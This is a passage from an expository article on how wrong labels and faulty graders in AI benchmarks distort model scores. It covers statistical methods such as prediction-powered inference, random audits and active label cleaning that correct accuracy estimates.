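| LegalBench tax cases, right answers of 96 | 8 → 91 | 9 → 87 | 8 → 88 |
| ConditionalQA, average score | 58.6% → 58.6% | 52.3% → 47.9% | 58.0% → 47.2% |

In RuleArena Tax, taxpayers must enter zero on the form if a certain subtraction gives a negative result, but the program that produced the answer key kept the negative number. In one case, the key showed a refund of $387 when the taxpayer owed $703. Applying the rule changed 27 of the 300 answers in the key. The order of the models stayed the same, but Haiku's lead over Gemma shrank from 14 correct answers to four.

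The LegalBench scorer deleted decimal points, so it read an answer of $259,487.13 as nearly $26 million. It also rejected every answer to the four cases where the correct tax was zero. Fixing both errors raised the scores from about 9% to more than 90% and moved Luna from first place to last. Xiao and Cai warn, however, that the new order may not be stable.

ConditionalQA's fault had the opposite effect, because its scorer left out any question for which it found no answer instead of counting it as a failure. Gemma gave no valid answer to 53 of the 285 questions and Luna gave none to 24, usually because their replies were not in the required format. Counting unanswered questions as failures widened Gemma's gap behind Haiku from less than a point to more than 11 points.

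Other graders accepted incomplete or incorrect work. In a test called TheAgentCompany, an agent has to tell managers what their equipment will cost and whether the budget covers it. Xiao and Cai submitted replies with the right totals but a missing or reversed verdict on the budget, and all of them got full credit. A scheduling task in WorkArena++ required gaps of at most one hour between appointments, but the grader allowed up to 24 hours. Xiao and Cai wrote these test cases themselves, so the cases show that the graders can miss such failures but not how often real agents benefit.

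Wrong labels can even become input noise. OpenExempt, a test on bankruptcy law, gives models the answers to earlier steps of a calculation, and some of those answers are too low. Xiao and Cai adapted 69 of its cases and tested three models on them. Haiku solved 50 cases when given the published answers, 68 when given corrected answers and all 69 when given none. The other two models solved 66 and 65 with the published answers and all 69 with none.

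### Do faulty items matter while scores are low?

The makers of a hard test can argue that a few faulty items do no harm while scores are low. If 3% of the items are faulty and a model fails 60% of the test, faulty items account for at most one failure in 20. The ranking of the seven models on Humanity's Last Exam partly supports this argument, since correcting about a quarter of the questions changed it only by breaking a tie.

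The reply assumes that only a few items are faulty, which is unlikely when the test's makers have kept the questions that models fail. On Humanity's Last Exam, faulty questions accounted for about 35% of Gemini 3 Pro's failures, even though its score was only 40%. Faults can also cause a low score. On the LegalBench tax cases, the models seemed to fail more than 90% of the time but actually failed less than 10%.

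Scores rise quickly, and faulty tasks can then explain a larger share of the remaining failures. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified in 2024, when the 82 faulty tasks could explain at most a quarter of its failures. By early 2026 they could explain most of the leading system's failures. Phan and colleagues plan to keep adding new questions to Humanity's Last Exam once models approach its ceiling. If they again accept only questions that the best models fail, a larger share of the new questions will have wrong answer keys unless the reviews also improve, because those models will be stronger than the ones used the first time.

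## Test designs that keep messy inputs and trusted labels

A tester can have both realistic inputs and correct labels by keeping every misspelled request and blurred photograph in the test and spending the whole budget on finding the right answer to each. When that costs too much, experts can check a small random sample of the test, and the tester can use their corrections to adjust the score on the rest.

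### Sampling real inputs and labelling them well

Suppose a company is testing an assistant that must understand requests like "book a flite from San Jose to NYC". It draws a random sample of the requests users sent last month, before any filter removes typos or fragments, so the test contains about the same share of messy requests as real use. If one kind of request is rare, the company can include extra examples and give each less weight in the overall score. If 3% of requests come from noisy streets, a random sample of 1,000 contains only about 30 of them, but the company could draw 300 and count each as a tenth of a request.

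The people who label these inputs can use evidence the model doesn't get, such as a phone call to the customer, a cleaner recording or a biopsy result. When Volkov and colleagues relabelled ImageNet, they found a photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper", a snake that non-experts can hardly tell from a sidewinder. A reverse image search led to a wildlife biologist in Utah and confirmed that the snake was a sidewinder, so they corrected the label and kept the photograph in the test. The label for a request too incomplete to answer can be a question about the missing detail, and the label for an unreadable eye photograph can be an instruction to retake it.

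A test can stay hard after careful labelling. Guo took 5,735 ImageNet photographs that at least 50 of 66 classifiers had got wrong. Another 36 models scored 22% on them, and about half of their errors were on photographs with wrong labels. For 444 of the photographs, two independent relabellings agreed that the picture showed the labelled class and no other. The same 36 models still scored only 44% on these. But this rule excluded every scene with several kinds of object, so the 444 are not typical of the photographs people take.

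### Correcting a large test with a small random audit

Expert labels for 10,000 requests may be too expensive. Dorner and Hardt's theorem suggests that one unchecked label per item may be enough if a team only wants to rank models, but an accurate score or robustness gap requires some trusted labels.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a way to combine the two kinds of label. They designed it for scientists who have a few careful measurements and many cheap predictions from a machine-learning model. In a test set, the published labels take the place of the predictions. Experts audit a random subset, and the team then calculates

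estimated accuracy = P_unaudited + (C_audited − P_audited),

where P is the model's score with the published labels and C its score with the corrected ones. Survey statisticians know this as the difference estimator.

Suppose a yes-or-no test has 10,000 unaudited items and 500 audited ones. The model's true accuracy is 90%, and 4% of the labels are wrong, independently of the model's errors. The noisy-score formula gives the model a score of about 86.8% with the published labels. The experts will find about 20 wrong labels among their 500 items. The model was right on about 18 of those 20 and wrong on two, so the corrections raise its audited score from 434 to 450 out of 500, a gain of 3.2 points. Adding this gain to 86.8% gives 90%, the true accuracy.

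The example assumes independent errors, but the method doesn't require them. If a model has learned the annotators' mistakes, the corrections lower its score on the audited items and therefore lower the estimate. Inverting the noisy-score formula failed for the crowd-labelled tweets in Chong and colleagues' study, but a random audit would, on average, have found the 7.3 points the model gained by repeating the crowd's errors. The same audit can also be used for every model, since the experts correct each label once and the team recalculates the difference for each model.

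The standard error of the estimate, a measure of its chance variation, is

√(v_P/N + v_D/n).

Here N is the number of unaudited items and n the number of audited ones. The model scores 1 or 0 on each item, and v_P is the variance of these scores when graded against the published labels. An audit changes an item's score by −1, 0 or +1, and v_D is the variance of these changes. The true accuracy lies within about two standard errors of the estimate 95% of the time.

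The table compares this method with scoring the model on the 500 audited items alone. The next-to-last column is for a version that gives the published labels less weight. The last column shows how many audited items would be needed to match the weighted estimate's precision without using the published labels.

| True accuracy | ρ | Standard error, audit alone | Full correction | Weighted correction | Equivalent audit |
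|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4% | 1.34 points | 0.95 | 0.81 (weight 0.69) | about 1,360 items |
| 90% | 10% | 1.34 points | 1.42 | 1.06 (weight 0.46) | about 800 items |
| 98% | 4% | 0.63 points | 0.91 | 0.53 (weight 0.31) | about 700 items |

When 4% of labels are wrong, the 10,000 unaudited items make the estimate for the 90% model much more precise. When 10% are wrong, adding those items makes the estimate slightly less precise than using the audit alone, because the audit changes so many scores that the size of the correction becomes uncertain. For this model, the full correction stops helping when ρ reaches about 9%.

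### How much the noisy labels are worth

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem by weighting the noisy labels:

estimated accuracy = C_audited + λ(P_unaudited − P_audited).

If the weight λ is 0, the published labels have no effect. If it is 1, the result is the full correction. The best weight is

λ = Cov(C, P)/((1 + n/N) × v_P),

where Cov(C, P) is the covariance of an item's corrected and published scores. It is high when the published labels usually give the model the same mark as the experts do. With this weight, the estimate is never less precise than the audit alone.

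But Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that when the noisy labels are no more accurate than the model, no unbiased method based on a uniformly random audit can save more than half of the expert labels. In the table's second row, the labels and the model are both 90% accurate. The 500 audited items give an estimate as precise as 800 expert labels would alone, and no such method could match more than 1,000. In the first row the labels are more accurate than the model, so the saving can be larger. In the third row the model is more accurate than the labels, so the labels help much less.

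Dorner and colleagues wrote mainly about language models that judge other models' answers, but they note that the theorem also covers crowd workers. In their experiments, using a model as judge rarely reduced the number of trusted labels needed by more than half, and did so only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

Weighting can also make the estimate worse than the audit alone when the audit is very small, because the team has to estimate the best weight from the audited items (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *No Free Lunch*). For normally distributed data, weighting helps only if the correlation between the cheap and trusted values exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of audited items. This threshold is 0.04 for 500 items and 0.24 for 20. The correlations in the table's three rows are 0.82, 0.62 and 0.55, so an audit of 500 is easily large enough.

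But right-or-wrong scores are not normally distributed, so the threshold is only a guide for them. If ρ is 4%, a sample of 20 has a 44% chance of containing no wrong label. The team would then make no correction and see no sign that one was needed. An audit big enough for a whole test may therefore be too small for its misspelled requests alone. Mani and colleagues also found that choosing the weight and calculating the score from the same audited items tends to make error margins too narrow.

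All these methods treat the audited labels as correct, so AI judges can't simply replace the experts. In the ImageNet-A sample that one annotator checked for Guo, two recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, jointly flagged only one of about 14 wrong labels. The same pair found about two thirds of the wrong labels among hard images from ImageNet itself, so a judge that does well on one test set may not do well on another.

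### Why an audit of flagged items is not enough

Auditors find more errors per hour by checking only suspicious items, but the resulting change in score can't be extended to the whole test. Suppose software flags 500 items, 250 of which have wrong labels, and the model answers 90% of those 250 correctly and matches the wrong label on the rest. Correcting the labels raises its score on the flagged items by 40 points. Adding those 40 points to an overall score of 86.8% would give an impossible accuracy of 126.8%.

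The team could apply the corrections only to the flagged items, but that would assume all the other labels are right. In Land and Bikel's audit, GPT-5.4 found fault with 81% of the 874 flagged questions and 3% of the roughly 18,300 others. At these rates, about 44% of the faulty questions were ones nobody had flagged.

A random audit avoids this problem because every item is equally likely to be chosen. On average, label errors are as common among the audited items as in the rest of the test set, and they help or hurt each model's score as much as they do there.

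Auditors can still favour suspicious items if they select items at random and record each item's chance of selection. Suppose each suspicious item has a one-in-two chance of being audited and every other item has a one-in-fifty chance. Each audited suspicious item then counts as two items, and each other audited item counts as 50. The estimate remains unbiased as long as every item has some chance of being audited.

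Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, tested this kind of random sampling on datasets for which they already had corrected labels. They divided each dataset into groups and sampled more from groups that were large or whose labels were hard to predict. They aimed to estimate the label error rate to within two percentage points, with a guarantee that would hold whenever the auditor stopped.

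| Dataset | Audits with the lottery | Audits with equal chances |
|---|---|---|
| Wildlife records from Kenya | 603 | 814 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs with crowd labels | 790 | 980 |
| ImageNet | 1,394 | 1,539 |
| News text with labelled names | 281 | 293 |

The savings ranged from 26% for the wildlife records to 4% for the news text. An older method that picked items in proportion to their predicted chance of being mislabelled typically needed more than 5,000 audits on the first two datasets. One likely reason is that an error in an item rated unlikely to be mislabelled gets a large weight, which makes the estimate unstable. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar approach to estimating a model's average error, using another model's predictions to choose the items and make the estimate more precise.

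### Cleaning the clearest errors first

Sometimes a team wants to repair the test set itself, for instance because other people will use it. Targeting suspicious items is then the right approach. Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2021), in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, give each item a priority score:

priority = noisiness − ambiguity.

Noisiness is high when a classifier gives the published label a low probability. If the item has one label, to which the classifier gives probability p, its noisiness is −ln p. Ambiguity is the entropy of the classifier's prediction, which is high when it spreads its probability over several classes. Here are three photographs labelled "cat":

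| Classifier's prediction | Noisiness | Ambiguity | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat 2%, dog 98% | 3.91 | 0.10 | 3.81 |
| Cat 40%, dog 60% | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| Cat 98%, dog 2% | 0.02 | 0.10 | −0.08 |

Reviewers take the highest-priority item and collect labels until one class has more votes than any other, counting the published label as a vote. Two new votes can overturn a clear mistake, but an ambiguous photograph may need many, so starting with the clear mistakes corrects the most labels for the money. As reviewers work through the list, the team can retrain the classifier on the corrected labels and rerank the remaining items.

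Bernhardt and colleagues simulated wrong labels for about 40% of 50,000 small photographs to test how label errors affect the choice of a model. The errors were random in one version and depended on the photograph in the other, where the training labels contained errors of the same kind. The table shows the second version for two classifiers with different methods of handling noisy training labels.

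| | True accuracy | With noisy labels | After cleaning 10% of items | After cleaning 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-teaching | 69.9% | 45.9% | 50.0% | 55.9% |
| Self-supervised pretraining | 65.8% | 46.5% | 49.9% | 55.3% |

The worse classifier scored higher on the noisy labels. Cleaning the labels on 10% of the photographs left the two almost tied, and cleaning 20% put the better classifier ahead by 0.6 points, although its true lead was 4.2 points. When the label errors were random, the ranking never changed, and cleaning 20% of the labels raised one classifier's score from 45.2% to 62.5%, still below its true score of 73.3%.

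The targeting worked well, since 87% of the labels in the first 10% of photographs were wrong, compared with about 40% in the whole set. But even after the second round of cleaning, the better classifier's score was 14 points too low. If experts had instead labelled a random 10%, or 5,000 photographs, scores on those alone would have had a standard error of about 0.65 points, and the true lead of 4.2 points would have been more than four standard errors. A random audit is therefore much better for measuring models, though targeted cleaning corrects more labels.

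A team can clean the suspicious items first and then draw a random audit from the whole set, including the cleaned items. In the worked example with a 90% accurate model, cleaning that reduced ρ from 10% to 4% would lower the weighted estimate's standard error from 1.06 points to 0.81.

Bernhardt and colleagues recommend cleaning evaluation data to an acceptable level before putting any resources into training labels, because a team with a noisy test set can't tell whether better training has helped. Since reviews guided by a model can favour that model, they also advise ranking items for review with a classifier that is trained only on the test set and excluded from the evaluation.

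### What to publish

A report on such a test should give the original accuracy, corrected accuracy and label error rate for each kind of input. The table gives these figures for the earlier made-up example of an exaggerated gap, with 10,000 unaudited and 500 audited requests of each kind. The margins are for 95% confidence.

| Requests | Label error rate | Original accuracy | Corrected accuracy |
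|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy | 2% | 88.4% | 90.0% ± 1.3 |
| Messy | 10% | 74.0% | 80.0% ± 2.5 |
| Robustness gap | | 14.4 points | 10.0 ± 2.8 points |

The original scores exaggerate the gap, but they are worth publishing because they allow comparisons with older results. The report should also list every removed item and the reason for removing it, so that others can put back items that were merely hard and rescore the models.

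Corrected accuracy also depends on whether predictions that match an old, wrong label still count as correct. When Guo counted predictions of classes absent from the picture as wrong, the best model's accuracy on ImageNet-Hard rose by only one point. When the newly found classes were accepted alongside the old label, accuracy rose by 8.0 points. Guo recommends that people who build tests from models' failures apply the same selection rule to a fully relabelled dataset and report how many wrong labels get through.

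Volkov and colleagues follow much of this advice in ReImageNet, their 2026 relabelling of ImageNet's 50,000 test photographs. They publish their annotations, class definitions and guidelines. They leave out of the scoring 1,886 photographs that show no ImageNet class, and report accuracy on the other 48,114 under both the original and the new labels. They also mark unusual images, such as those where the object is a toy or drawing, or where a viewer must read text to identify it. The table's last three columns use the new labels and cover only photographs that show a single class.

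| Model | Old labels | New labels | Single-class photographs | Toys and drawings | Text needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5% | 77.6% | 77.9% | 75.6% | 87.3% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 87.1% | 88.2% | 88.8% | 79.0% | 82.0% |
| EVA-02 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 91.5% | 87.3% | 95.4% |

EfficientNetV2, a classifier trained on ImageNet, loses 9.8 points on toys and drawings. GPT-5.4 loses 2.3, which could be chance because there are only 410 such photographs. In two large groups, the published counts show that the old label was wrong for 8.8% of photographs with one ImageNet class and 8.3% of those with several.

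Volkov and colleagues estimated a minimum number of wrong labels in six related robustness tests that they had not relabelled, using cases where GPT-5.4 and another strong model gave the same answer. These shared answers were wrong 4.7% of the time on the relabelled ImageNet and conflicted with the label 11.2% of the time on ImageNet-V2. The researchers attribute the difference to wrong labels, and so estimate that at least 436 of ImageNet-V2's 10,000 photographs are mislabelled. This assumes that the two models are no more likely to make the same mistake on the new photographs than on ImageNet, which may not be true of tests designed to be hard.

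ReImageNet's labels are much better than the originals, but its photographs date from 2012. A company would still have to collect and label its own users' photographs to learn how well a model handles them.
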